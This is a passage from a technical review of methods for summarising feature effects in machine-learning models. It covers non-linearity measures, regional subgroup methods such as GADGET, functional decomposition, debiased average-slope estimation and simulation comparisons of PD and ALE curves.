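A forward difference compares two points and contains no information about the predictions between them. If a model predicts that a patient's diabetes risk will be 5 percentage points higher in ten years, it may or may not predict an increase of 2.5 points in five years. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore propose a non-linearity measure to report alongside the effect. Let t run from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at the end, and write:

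- p(t) = f(x + th, z), the prediction along the way
- s(t) = p(0) + t·[p(1) − p(0)], the straight line (secant) between the two end points
- p̄, the average of p(t) over the step

The measure is then

1 − ∫ [p(t) − s(t)]² dt / ∫ [p(t) − p̄]² dt

with both integrals from 0 to 1. It works like R², with the straight line as the model and the average prediction as the baseline. A value of 1 means that the prediction changes in a straight line. At 0 the line describes the predictions no better than their average does, and below 0 it describes them worse.

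The table works through three steps of length 1 for f = x².

| Step | Slope at the start | Forward difference | Squared deviation from the secant | Squared deviation from the mean | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.089 | 0.625 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.0056 | −5 |
| 5 to 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.033 | 10.09 | 0.997 |

In the second row, the prediction falls from 0.25 to 0 and then rises back to 0.25. The forward difference of 0 is correct but would suggest that the prediction stays constant throughout, whereas the value of −5 indicates that it changes along the way.

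The squared deviation from the secant is the same in all three rows because a parabola's second derivative is constant. The measure differs only because the prediction changes by different amounts. It therefore reflects curvature relative to the size of the change, and a shorter step doesn't always improve it. With x², the measure is 0.625 for any step that starts at 0, however short.

Scholbeck and colleagues treat any value below 0 as clearly nonlinear and use 0.9 as a cautious threshold for calling an effect approximately linear. These thresholds are harder to apply to trees. If the prediction jumps once, halfway through the step, the measure is 0.67, even though the whole change happens at a single point. If the jump comes after a tenth of the step, the measure is −1.7. If there is no jump, both integrals are zero and the measure is undefined.

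When several covariates change together, the measure covers only the path on which they all change in proportion. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) list this among the limitations in *fmeffects*, a software package for these methods. For example, a high value for a joint change in age and weight doesn't show that the prediction would change steadily if weight changed first and age later.

### Subgroups with similar effects

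The non-linearity measure describes one observation's step, so it can't repair an average over observations whose effects differ. Scholbeck and colleagues' remedy for that is to divide the data into groups with similar effects and report an average for each:

1. Choose a step and compute the forward difference for every observation.
2. Fit a regression tree that predicts these differences from the covariates.
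3. Average the differences within each leaf of the tree.

Each leaf is a subgroup with a short description, such as "wines with more than 11.4% alcohol". Scholbeck and colleagues want effects to be similar within groups and different between them. They also want every observation to belong to exactly one group, and the groups to be large and to change little when the data change slightly. They use a kind of tree that splits only where an association is statistically significant.

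An earlier version of the paper applied the method to housing in Boston. A support vector machine predicted the median value of owner-occupied homes in each census tract, and Scholbeck and colleagues measured how the prediction changed when the average number of rooms per home rose by one. They report an AME of $5,430. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the absolute value of their average, was 0.68. The tree divided the tracts into four groups. In one group of 113 tracts, with relatively small homes and few residents classed in the dataset as "lower status", an extra room raised the predicted value by $6,790 on average, with a coefficient of variation of 0.31.

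These figures imply that the standard deviation fell from about $3,700 to about $2,100. The subgroup average describes its tracts better than the overall average does, but a typical tract still differs from it substantially. The coefficient of variation also works poorly when effects cancel, because it divides by an average close to zero, and for f = x·z it is infinite.

A second Boston example was less successful. Scholbeck and colleagues lowered the crime rate by five units and dropped the tracts that this change would have moved outside the training data. Only 106 tracts remained, all of which had started with high crime rates. The coefficient of variation of the effects was 0.32 before the tree split the tracts into three groups. It fell to 0.06 and 0.04 in two groups but rose to 0.65 in the third, which held the 30 tracts with the most crime. A tree reduces the total spread of effects,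 but effects within a single group can still vary more than they do across the whole dataset.

### Regional methods for curves

A tree grown on forward differences splits wherever the effect changes, whether the cause is an interaction or nonlinearity. For f = x², it would cut the range of x into intervals, although a single parabola describes every observation. Other regional methods try to isolate interactions by grouping whole curves.

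REPID, published in 2022, does this for the individual curves of one covariate. Herbinger and Wright's group later extended it, as GADGET, to several covariates at once and to ALE and Shapley values. The algorithm first shifts each curve to average zero, because curves that differ only in height don't indicate an interaction. At each grid value, it then adds up the squared distances between the curves and their average. It tries every split on the candidate covariates, keeps the one that leaves the smallest total distance within the two groups, and repeats the search inside each group.

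For f = x·z, the curves are lines with slopes of +1 and −1. Splitting on z puts all the rising lines in one group and the falling lines in the other, so the remaining distance is zero. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, with enough splits, the distance always reaches zero if the candidates include every covariate involved in an interaction.

They also applied GADGET to a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington. A single split, between working days and other days, removed 88% of the interaction-related spread in the two covariates they examined, the hour and the type of day. On working days, the hour curve peaks at the rush hours and dips around noon. On other days, the pattern reverses. The ALE curve for all days together doesn't show this difference.

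Regions can also reduce the problems that correlated covariates cause. Explanation methods often disagree about the same model, and *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces this to differences in how much of an interaction they credit to each covariate and whether they account for correlation. Its example is f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1 and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is +1. Over the whole dataset, one method gives x₁ no effect and another gives it the full 3x₁x₂. Where x₂ is +1, both give 3x₁. Similarly, once x₃ is fixed, it no longer matters whether a method conditions on x₃ when explaining x₄. GRANITE searches for regions in which two chosen methods agree as closely as possible.

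*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the spread of local effects only to find the regions, so that it can fit a model that is additive within each one. The spread suits this purpose because it is also the smallest squared error that any single curve can achieve in a region. *Regional Explanations* (2026) groups observations by how important each covariate is to the accuracy of their predictions. Observations in the same group may have very different covariate values, and some "undecidable" observations belong to several groups. The groups may fit the model's behaviour better, but they are harder to describe than a region such as "working days".

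### Main effects and interactions

Functional decomposition keeps the whole dataset together and divides the model into parts instead:

f(x) = g₀ + Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ<ₖ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The constant g₀ is the average prediction. Each main effect gⱼ depends on one covariate, each gⱼₖ is an interaction between two, and the remaining terms involve three or more. If the covariates are independent, requiring each term to average to zero over each of its own covariates makes the decomposition unique. The main effects are then the PD curves, shifted to average zero.

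Consider f = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal covariates. Its parts are:

- g₀ = 1/2
- g₁ = x₁
- g₂ = (x₂² − 1)/2
- g₁₂ = x₁x₂

The last three have variances of 1, 0.5 and 1, so the interaction accounts for 40% of the variance of the predictions. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, a common measure of interaction strength, estimates this share. For f = x·z with x averaging zero, both main effects vanish and the interaction accounts for 100%. An analyst who sees this figure next to an AME of zero knows that the AME is the wrong summary.

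The decomposition is less clear-cut when features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ usually rise together, the term x₁x₂ looks partly like a curve in x₁ alone, and methods differ in how they divide it between main effects and interaction. The H-statistic relies on PD, so it has the same problem with extrapolation. It also has no agreed threshold. In simulations by Herbinger and colleagues, a covariate with no influence on the outcome still had H-statistic values above zero.

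A black-box model could in principle need terms of every order, and nobody can plot a function of six covariates, so it matters how much of a model the low-order terms can reproduce. In *midr*, Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) used least squares to fit main effects and pairwise interactions to the predictions of a neural network trained on 2,000 simulated observations with ten covariates. The 10 main effects and 45 pairwise terms left only 0.12% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained on the training data and 0.53% on new data.

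This was an easy test, since the covariates were independent and the simulated outcome contained no interaction among three or more of them. Asashiba and colleagues also repeated Apley's experiment with 50 neural networks and two strongly correlated covariates. Their main effects stayed close to the truth and to the ALE curves, while the PD curves again deviated from it. The number of pairs remains an obstacle, since it grows from 45 with ten covariates to 1,596 with 57.

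### How well the subgroups hold up

Small changes in the data can change a decision tree completely, because each split depends on the ones before it. In the wine example, Scholbeck and colleagues drew 500 random subsets, each containing 63.2% of the data, and got the same split every time, though they had asked for only one split and the interaction was strong. Löwe and colleagues warn that subgroups found this way generally have high variance.

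Correlation makes the splits less reliable. Herbinger and colleagues took the simulation with slopes of +3 and −3 and varied the correlation between x₁ and x₃, running each setting 30 times. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always correctly split first on x₃. At 0.9, when applied to the neural network, the version based on PD split first on the wrong covariate in 30% of runs, while the version based on ALE never did. The network's test error was 0.104, close to the noise variance of 0.09, so its accuracy did not indicate a problem.

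Another simulation had interactions among up to four covariates. The slope of x₁ was 1, 4, −1, −3 or −5, depending on whether other covariates were above or below zero, so there were five true regions. The table shows how many of these regions GADGET found in 30 runs.

| Model | Curves used | Fewest regions | Median | Most regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | PD | 2 | 5 | 7 |
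| Boosted trees | ALE | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Random forest | PD | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Random forest | ALE | 3 | 9 | 16 |

The first split was correct in every run, so the coarse division is reliable even when the number of regions is not. ALE, which is safer for correlated covariates, tended to produce too many regions.

This kind of search can miss some interactions. Suppose f = x·z·w, where z and w are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The slope of x is z·w. After a split on z alone, half the slopes in each group are still +1 and half are −1, and the same is true after a split on w alone. Only splitting on both separates the rising lines from the falling ones. If an algorithm judges one split at a time, the first split brings no improvement, so the algorithm might stop with a flat average curve. The proof that GADGET eventually removes all the spread doesn't apply if the stopping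 rule ends the search before the first split.

The opposite error is to split on an interaction that isn't in the population. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome in which x₁ interacts with x₂, and added a covariate x₃ that was nearly a copy of x₂. GADGET also split on x₃. That split may still describe the fitted model correctly, since the model could have used x₃ in place of x₂, but it would mislead someone studying the population. They reduced such errors with a screening step, which repeatedly shuffles the outcomes, refits the model and measures how much the curves differ by chance. GADGET then considers only covariates whose curves differ by more than this.

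Even correct subgroups are of little use if there are too many to take in. Herbinger and colleagues tried GADGET on a random forest that classifies 4,601 emails as spam or not from 57 covariates. Two rounds of screening reduced the covariates of interest to 12, and GADGET then found five regions, which removed 67% of the interaction-related spread. They present this as a reduction from 57 plots to 12, but each plot now has five curves, one per region, for a total of 60, and a third of the spread remains. More splits would reduce it further but add more curves. GRANITE is also meant to avoid producing too many regions, but a suitable number depends on the reader as much as on the model.

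### When the average is the right answer

Scholbeck and colleagues argue against summarising a nonlinear model in one number, but they accept that the AME correctly gives the average effect. Sometimes that is all a user needs. Suppose a health service wants to know how many more cases a model predicts when every patient weighs 5 kg more. It can multiply the number of patients by the AME of a 5 kg increase. With 100,000 patients and an AME of 0.02, the model predicts 2,000 more cases, however unevenly the extra risk is distributed. If the health service had subgroup effects instead, it would have to combine them to get the same total.

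The average also has practical advantages, because it uses all the data and the analyst can define it before seeing any results. Subgroup averages use fewer observations, and the subgroups are found by searching the data. For the 30 high-crime tracts in Boston, Scholbeck and colleagues report an average effect of 0.86 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.07. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the group as fixed in advance when the tree selected it using the same effects. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the fitted model, which matters if the aim is to estimate an effect in the population.

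An average effect needs a stated population. For a categorical covariate, Löwe and colleagues' software averages only over observations that don't already have the chosen category. For example, it averages the effect of rain on bike rentals over dry days, whereas the usual econometric version compares rain with no rain on every day. The two averages can differ if dry days are also warmer.

An average effect also doesn't transfer to a population with a different mix of subgroups. In the model x·z, the AME of x is 0 when half the observations have z = +1, but 0.6 when 80% do. The subgroup effects of +1 and −1 are the same in both populations. A decision-maker who can treat subgroups differently needs these separate effects. For example, a winemaker who trusted the wine model and read its effects causally would raise the pH of only the weaker wines.

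Subgroups matter most when asking whether a model treats particular people differently. Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine to reproduce high and low risk classifications for 3,373 defendants in the COMPAS data. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET divided the defendants into four groups by age and number of prior crimes. The difference by ethnicity was larger among defendants over 32 with many prior crimes and those under 32 with few than in the other two groups, where it was small.

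## Estimating an effect in the population from a flexible model

A researcher studying the population wants to know the average slope of the true conditional mean μ(x, z):

θ = E[∂μ/∂x]

The obvious estimate of θ is the AME of the fitted model f. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it uses f in place of μ. For machine-learning models it is often poor, even when f predicts well. The remedy is to fit a second model, for x itself, and use it to correct the plug-in estimate.

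### Why accurate predictions can give a bad average slope

Training algorithms minimise prediction errors, but two models with almost the same predictions can have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a model changes no prediction by more than 0.01 but changes some slopes by 10. The average slope of a tree ensemble is zero regardless of the data.

Averaging mostly cancels the slope errors caused by rapid wiggles in the fitted function, but not those caused by regularisation, which tend to have the same sign. Regularisation includes penalties, early stopping and similar devices that keep a model from fitting noise, and it usually flattens the fitted function. For example, if μ = x and the fitted model is f = 0.9x, the average slope is 0.9, which is 10% too low. Some flattening still improves prediction, because it reduces the error from noise by more than the error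 it adds.

This bias shrinks as the sample grows, but often more slowly than the standard error. The standard error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while a flexible model's errors may shrink only in proportion to, say, n^(−1/4). At those rates, increasing the sample from 10,000 observations to a million reduces the standard error by a factor of 10 but the bias by a factor of only about 3. The confidence interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks, so it contains the true effect less and less often. Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness, because refitting a model to resampled data shows how much the estimates vary but not a bias they all share.

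A simulation in Yu (2026), *Identification and Estimation of Optimal Continuous Treatment Effects*, shows how bad this can get. The true average slope was 1, and one method estimated it by averaging the slopes of a quadratic regression on the covariate and its estimated conditional density. The table gives the results over 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size.

| Observations | Mean estimate | Standard error | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
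| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.882 | 0.232 | 92.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.896 | 0.094 | 81.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.897 | 0.059 | 55.3% |

This is an extreme case, because the bias stayed near −0.10 at every sample size. The quadratic form was presumably too rigid. A more flexible model's bias would shrink as the sample grew, though not necessarily fast enough.

### Correcting the average with the residuals

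The corrected estimate adds a term for each observation:

(1/n) Σᵢ [∂f/∂x(xᵢ, zᵢ) − ρ̂(xᵢ, zᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, zᵢ))]

Here yᵢ is the observed outcome, so yᵢ − f(xᵢ, zᵢ) is the residual. The function ρ̂ estimates the score, which is the slope in x of the log density of x given z:

ρ(x, z) = ∂ log p(x | z) / ∂x

If x is normally distributed given z, with mean m(z) and variance s², the score is −(x − m(z))/s², so the correction multiplies each residual by (x − m(z))/s². If the fitted model is too flat, the residuals tend to be positive where x is high and negative where it is low. The products are then positive on average, and their average adds back the missing slope. In the example with f = 0.9x, let x be standard normal with no other covariates. The score is −x, and the correction averages 0.1, which raises the estimate from 0.9 to 1.

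In practice the score also has to come from data. Klyne and Shah show why errors in f and ρ̂ matter less than one might expect:

1. For a smooth function g, integration by parts gives E[∂g/∂x] = −E[ρg], provided that g times the density of x falls to zero at both ends of its range.
2. Therefore θ = −E[ρμ], and the average slope of the fitted model is −E[ρf].
3. At given values of x and z, the residual averages μ − f, because the noise in y averages zero. The correction therefore averages −E[ρ̂(μ − f)].
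4. Adding the average slope and the correction, then subtracting θ, leaves a bias of E[(ρ − ρ̂)(μ − f)].

The bias is the average of the error in the score times the error in the prediction. It is zero if either the score or the prediction model is exactly right, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. When both are wrong, the bias is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors. Suppose the estimated score in the example is −0.8x instead of −x. The corrected estimate is 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98, so a 10% error in the prediction model and a 20% error in the score produce a 2% bias. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the bias becomes negligible next to the standard error.

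Step 3 assumes that the fitted model is unrelated to the noise in the observations it is applied to. A model trained on those same observations has absorbed some of their noise, so its residuals are too small. In the extreme case it reproduces every outcome exactly, all the residuals are zero, and the correction disappears. Cross-fitting avoids this:

1. Divide the data at random into, say, five parts.
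2. Fit f and ρ̂ on four of the parts.
3. Compute the slope and the correction for each observation in the fifth.
4. Repeat until every part has been left out once, and average over all observations.

The standard error comes from the spread of the n corrected values. The estimate depends somewhat on the random division, so *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) recommends repeating the procedure and taking the mean or median of the estimates.

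Econometricians use the name "double" or "debiased" machine learning for this combination of an error-cancelling correction and cross-fitting. It works with many algorithms, but the estimate can still be poor if the algorithm is badly chosen. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) warns that no single algorithm is best in all settings. Ahrens and colleagues suggest combining the predictions of several algorithms, weighting each by how well it predicts new data.

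### Slopes from trees and a simpler score

Two obstacles remain for the average slope. Tree ensembles have no useful ∂f/∂x, and the score is hard to estimate because it involves dividing by a density that may be close to zero. Klyne and Shah cite a limit on how accurately any method can be guaranteed to estimate the score. With ten covariates and a score whose own slope is bounded, the mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as much data. With one covariate, it takes about six times as much.

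To solve the problem with trees, they smooth the fitted model. They replace the prediction at x with a weighted average of the predictions at nearby values of x, using weights from a normal curve of width h and keeping z fixed. A sudden jump of one unit becomes a gradual rise of the same size, which has a slope. They choose the largest h that doesn't noticeably worsen the error on held-out data. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the smoothed model's error shrinks at the same rate as the original's and its slopes become accurate enough for the correction to work.

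For the score, they assume a location–scale model:

x = m(z) + σ(z) · ε

The other covariates z may change the mean and the spread of x in any way, but the standardised error ε has the same distribution at every z. An analyst can then use any regression method to predict x from z, estimate the spread from the sizes of the errors, divide the errors by that spread, and estimate the score of ε alone. This replaces a ten-dimensional problem with two ordinary regressions and a one-dimensional problem. The error in the full score is at most a multiple of the sum of the errors in estimating the mean, the spread and the score of ε.

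Klyne and Shah tested the method in 18 simulated settings, repeating each 1,000 times. The settings combined three outcome functions (linear in x, nonlinear but additive, and nonlinear with an interaction) with six sources of covariates. Five sources were artificial, each with 1,000 observations of x and nine other covariates, and differed in the distribution of ε. The sixth was a real dataset of 9,915 observations on American pension plans, with income as x, for which the location–scale model is not guaranteed to hold. The prediction model was a boosted tree ensemble.

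The 95% intervals contained the true average slope at least 87% of the time in every setting, and close to 95% of the time in most. For a competing method that used numerical differences for the slope and a quadratic approximation for the score, coverage was only 78% in the worst setting, and the estimates were noticeably biased in most settings. A method that assumed a linear effect of x, but allowed any effect of z, gave narrow and reliable intervals when the assumption was true, but in some settings where it was false, the intervals almost never contained the true slope.

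They also applied the methods to the real outcome in the pension data, net financial assets:

| Method | Average slope in income | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Klyne and Shah | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Numerical differences, quadratic score | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic basis functions | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Linear in income, flexible in the rest | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.93 | 0.03 |

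All five estimates are clearly positive, but the two from methods that assume a linear effect of income are much larger than the other three, which are all below 0.5. Klyne and Shah take this as a sign that the true effect is nonlinear.

The method's weak point is the location–scale assumption, which fails if, for example, incomes are symmetrically distributed among young people and strongly skewed among older ones. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023), in *Optimally weighted average derivative effects*, object that the correction is then suboptimal. Klyne and Shah accept that the resulting bias may matter in very large datasets, where standard errors are small. They suggest applying the assumption separately within regions of z, but leave this for future work.

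One can also estimate the correction without a formula for it. The function −ρ is a Riesz representer, a weight function whose average product with any suitable f equals the quantity of interest, here the average slope of f. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this property is enough to build a correction even when the weights have no known formula. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) treats ordinary regression as a special case of learning such weights. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Continuous Treatment Effects in Panel Data with Endogeneity* (2026) estimates a correction of this kind for data that follow the same units over time, where past events may influence later values of x.

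### No useful test is free of assumptions

A 5% test of the hypothesis θ = 0 should reject it at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true. Klyne and Shah point out that, if z is continuous, any test that meets this requirement for every possible distribution also rejects at most 5% of the time when θ is not zero. Such a test is no better at detecting an effect than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

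The hypothesis θ = 0 includes every case in which x and y are unrelated once z is known. An earlier theorem by Shah and Peters shows that no test can distinguish all such cases from a real relationship. When z is continuous, no two observations have the same value of z, so an analyst can't compare people with different x and identical z. An association between x and y could therefore always come from a very jagged dependence of both on z.

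A useful test has to rule out such cases, usually by assuming that the relationships are smooth enough for the algorithm to learn at the required rate. Confidence intervals need the same kind of assumption, since checking whether an interval contains zero is itself a test. Flexible methods don't need the analyst to specify the shape of μ, but their intervals still depend on an assumption that no one can fully verify from the data.

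### Targets that are easier to estimate

Some statisticians avoid the score by changing the question. Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, set out what a good summary of a covariate's effect should do. It should equal the familiar regression coefficient when the regression model is correct, and work for continuous and categorical covariates alike. Estimating it shouldn't require a model of a density. It should also be a weighted average of what one would report for people with the same z. For an ordinary continuous outcome, their choice is

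E[Cov(x, y | z)] / E[Var(x | z)]

To estimate it, an analyst predicts y from z, predicts x from z, and regresses the residuals of y on the residuals of x. This method uses no slopes or scores. For other outcomes, such as yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst replaces y with its conditional mean on the scale of the regression model, such as the log-odds.

If the effect of x is linear and the same for everyone, this quantity is its coefficient. Otherwise it is a weighted average of slopes, and groups in which x varies more get more weight. Suppose a population has two equally large groups. In one, the slope is 1 and x has a variance of 4. In the other, the slope is 3 and the variance is 1. The average slope is 2, but the weighted average is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3)/5 = 1.4. The pension estimates of 0.46 and 0.86 may therefore differ partly because they measure different quantities.

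The standard errors must also allow for effects that differ between people. In a simulation by Vansteelandt and Dukes with 50 observations and a yes-or-no covariate, standard errors that assumed a constant effect gave intervals with 87.3% coverage. Their own standard errors gave 94.9%, although the two sets of estimates had similar bias.

Hines and colleagues also study a version that computes Cov(x, y | z)/Var(x | z) for each z before averaging. This version weights each group by its size and gives 2 in the example. They acknowledge that critics may see such targets as "moving the goalposts", but consider them appealing when data are scarce or noisy, or when an analysis is exploratory and nobody is planning a specific intervention.

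Under some conditions the goalposts don't move at all. Schäper (2025), in *Residualised Treatment Intensity and the Estimation of Average Partial Effects*, assumes that x equals a function of z plus an independent error with mean zero, and asks when a regression on that error gives the exact average slope. The answer depends on how μ curves in x:

- If μ is linear in x, the error can have any distribution.
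- If μ is quadratic, the error's third moment must be zero, as in any symmetric distribution.
- If μ is cubic, the error must also have the kurtosis of a normal distribution.
- If the error is normal, any polynomial will do, whatever its degree.

In each case the coefficients of the polynomial may depend on z in any way. The average slope and the regression coefficient differ, for example, when y = x² with no other covariates and x has an exponential distribution with rate 1, shifted to have mean zero. The average slope is then 0, but the regression coefficient is 2 because x is skewed.

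Yu chooses the weights that give the most precise estimate, which puts more weight on observations whose outcomes are less noisy. If the noise is equal everywhere, the target is the same as that of Vansteelandt and Dukes. The approach also works when x has a sharp limit, such as investment that can't fall below zero, or a gap, such as a range of doses that nobody received. The corrected AME has trouble with sharp limits because step 1 of its derivation needs a density that falls to zero. If x is uniformly distributed, for example, the score is zero throughout the range, so the correction does nothing.

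The drawback of the most precise target is that it depends on the noise. In Yu's simulation, the average slope was 1 and the target of Vansteelandt and Dukes was 0.986 regardless of the noise. The most precise target was also 0.986 with constant noise, but it dropped to 0.804 when the noise varied with one of the other covariates, although the effect of x had not changed. The benefit was a standard error of 0.065 instead of 0.074 at 5,000 observations. That tradeoff seems poor for anyone who wants to know the size of the average effect, but more reasonable for someone who only wants to detect an effect.

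### When the population effect is also causal

The word "debiased" refers to errors in estimating the population effect. A debiased estimate can still be far from the causal effect. The two are equal if there is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same z, the value of x is unrelated to the outcomes Y(x) they would have at each possible x. Under this condition and some smoothness requirements,

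θ = lim (1/δ) E[Y(X + δ) − Y(X)] as δ shrinks to zero

which is the average change in the outcome, per unit, if someone raised everybody's x by a tiny amount. The condition fails in Athey's hotel example, because the chain has no full record of demand.

Yu needs only the weaker condition that x is unrelated to the average of the potential outcomes given z. Cautious firms may then invest less because their returns are volatile, as long as their average returns at each level of investment match those of similar firms. The condition still rules out the hotel case, where unrecorded demand affects average occupancy.

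PD curves have a causal reading too. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the PD formula is identical to the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993:

E[Y | do(x)] = ∫ E[Y | x, z] dP(z)

The left side is the expected outcome if someone set x to a given value for everybody. The right side is PD with the true conditional mean in place of the fitted model. The two sides are equal if z meets two conditions:

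- No covariate in z is a consequence of x.
- The covariates in z block every "back-door path" between x and y, which roughly means that they account for all common causes of the two.

Adding covariates doesn't always help with the second condition. Suppose z is affected by two unrecorded variables, one that also affects x and one that also affects y. Holding z fixed then creates an association between x and y that isn't part of the effect of x on y.

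Zhao and Hastie apply this to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They think it is reasonable to assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other covariates, such as crime or the number of rooms. PD curves from three black-box models are roughly flat up to a fairly high concentration of nitrogen oxides and then drop. If the other covariates account for all common causes, the drop is a causal effect. They leave open whether remaining confounding explains it, and say that such plots should be used to suggest causal hypotheses, not as a replacement for randomised experiments or carefully designed observational studies.

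The same dataset shows how an effect can describe the model correctly but be the wrong causal effect. Homes farther from Boston's employment centres tend to be more expensive. But in a random forest that also includes crime and other features of the area, the predicted price falls with distance, mainly very close to the centres. This is likely because crime is a mediator, a variable through which distance affects prices. The forest's curves hold crime fixed, so they leave out this part of the effect.

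Suppose moving an area one unit farther out lowers prices by $1,000 directly, but also reduces crime, which raises prices by $3,000. The total effect is +$2,000. A model that includes crime will give −$1,000, which is the correct effect of distance at a fixed level of crime. A planner choosing a site for a new employment centre needs the total effect, because crime would change as well.

In this example the planner could leave crime out of the model. But if employers also avoid areas with high crime, crime is both a cause and a consequence of distance, and neither the model with crime nor the one without it gives the total effect.

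## Simulations in which the true effect is known

The true effect of pollution on Boston house prices is unknown, so researchers cannot check a PD curve against it. In a simulation, they choose the function that generates the outcome, so they know the true effect of every covariate. They generate covariates, compute the outcome, add noise, fit a black-box model and measure the gap between the model effects and the true population effects.

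### Four sources of error

An effect curve can miss the true curve because the model is wrong or because the analyst averaged over too few observations. Heiß and colleagues divide each of these errors into a systematic part and a random part. At any value of x, the mean squared error of a PD or ALE curve is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

- Model bias is the error that would remain after averaging the curves of many models, each fitted to a new training set.
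- Estimation bias is the systematic error from computing the curve on a finite dataset. For PD it is zero if the model was not trained on that dataset. For ALE it also includes errors from cutting x into intervals, some of which may be empty.
- Model variance is the variation in the curve from one training set to another.
- Estimation variance is the variation in the curve when the analyst keeps the same model but averages over a different sample.

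Estimation variance comes mostly from interactions. If x doesn't interact with anything in the model, its individual curves are parallel, and any sample of them gives a PD curve of the same shape. If x does interact, the variance of the PD estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For ALE with K intervals containing equal numbers of observations, the rate is closer to K/n, because each average uses only the observations in one interval.

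Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three functions. The first was the earlier example, x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9. The other two, a standard test function by Friedman and a physics formula for the interference of two waves, had independent covariates. They generated datasets of 1,250 or 10,000 observations with four to seven covariates, two of which had no effect. They fitted XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and an additive model with a smooth curve for each covariate and a smooth surface for each pair. They tuned one version of each model to predict well and deliberately made another overfit. They repeated everything 30 times with new data.

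The table shows the mean squared error of the curve for x₁ in the correlated setting. The models are the tuned versions, with 1,250 observations and curves computed on the training data. PD and ALE have different true curves here, so each method's error is measured against its own true curve.

| Model | PD | ALE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.005 | 0.002 |

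XGBoost's PD curve was badly wrong. The true curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, and an error of 0.28 is roughly what a line with half that slope would give. Variance accounts for only 0.011 of the 0.281, and the rest is bias, probably caused by extrapolation into the empty corners. More data reduced the error proportionally much less for PD than for ALE. With 10,000 observations instead of 1,250, XGBoost's error on held-out data fell from 0.30 to 0.18 for PD and from 0.047 to 0.005 for ALE.

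The additive model did well partly because the true function is a sum of two curves and one product, which the model can represent almost exactly. Its penalty on rough surfaces also makes the fit continue smoothly into the corners. The overfitted version had the same form but a much weaker penalty, and it extrapolated badly. With 10,000 observations, its PD error on held-out data was 0.22, worse than that of the tuned XGBoost model, although its ALE error was only 0.002.

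When the covariates were independent, PD was more accurate than ALE. The two methods have the same true curve in that case, so their errors are directly comparable. For the tuned XGBoost model with 1,250 observations, the held-out error for x₁ on Friedman's function was 0.042 for PD and 0.141 for ALE. On the wave formula, it was 0.040 for PD and 0.104 for ALE. The additive model lost its advantage on the wave formula, where four covariates interact at once. Its PD error was 0.043, about the same as XGBoost's 0.040.

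### Training data or held-out data

Analysts disagree about which data to use for an effect curve. Some prefer held-out data because the model may have overfitted the training set, while others prefer the training set because it is larger. Heiß and colleagues compared three options: training the model and computing the curve on all the data; training on 80% and computing the curve on the other 20%; and five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data as in cross-fitting and averages the five curves.

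These are the errors for x₁ in the correlated setting, again for the tuned XGBoost model and 1,250 observations:

| Data used for the curve | PD | ALE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Held-out 20% | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Cross-validation | 0.295 | 0.032 |

The bias that people worry about when PD and ALE are computed on training data was negligible, even in the overfitted models. Debiased estimates need cross-fitting because they use residuals, but PD and ALE use only covariate values and predictions. An overfitted model's curve is distorted on any dataset, so computing it on new data doesn't remove the distortion.

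Holding data out has two disadvantages. The model learns from 1,000 observations instead of 1,250, and the curve averages over only 250. With about 100 intervals, ALE then has two or three observations in each. For the overfitted XGBoost model, the variance of the ALE curve for x₁ was 0.10 on the training data and 0.53 on the held-out data. Estimation variance accounted for 0.49 of that 0.53.

Cross-validation is useful when a model may be overfitted, because averaging five fits cancels some of their errors. For the PD curve of the overfitted XGBoost model, it reduced the variance from 0.082 to 0.051. For a well-tuned model, the training data are good enough, at least in simulations of this size. Bias from using training data is still mathematically possible, and Heiß and colleagues tested only two kinds of model.

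### Spillover between correlated covariates

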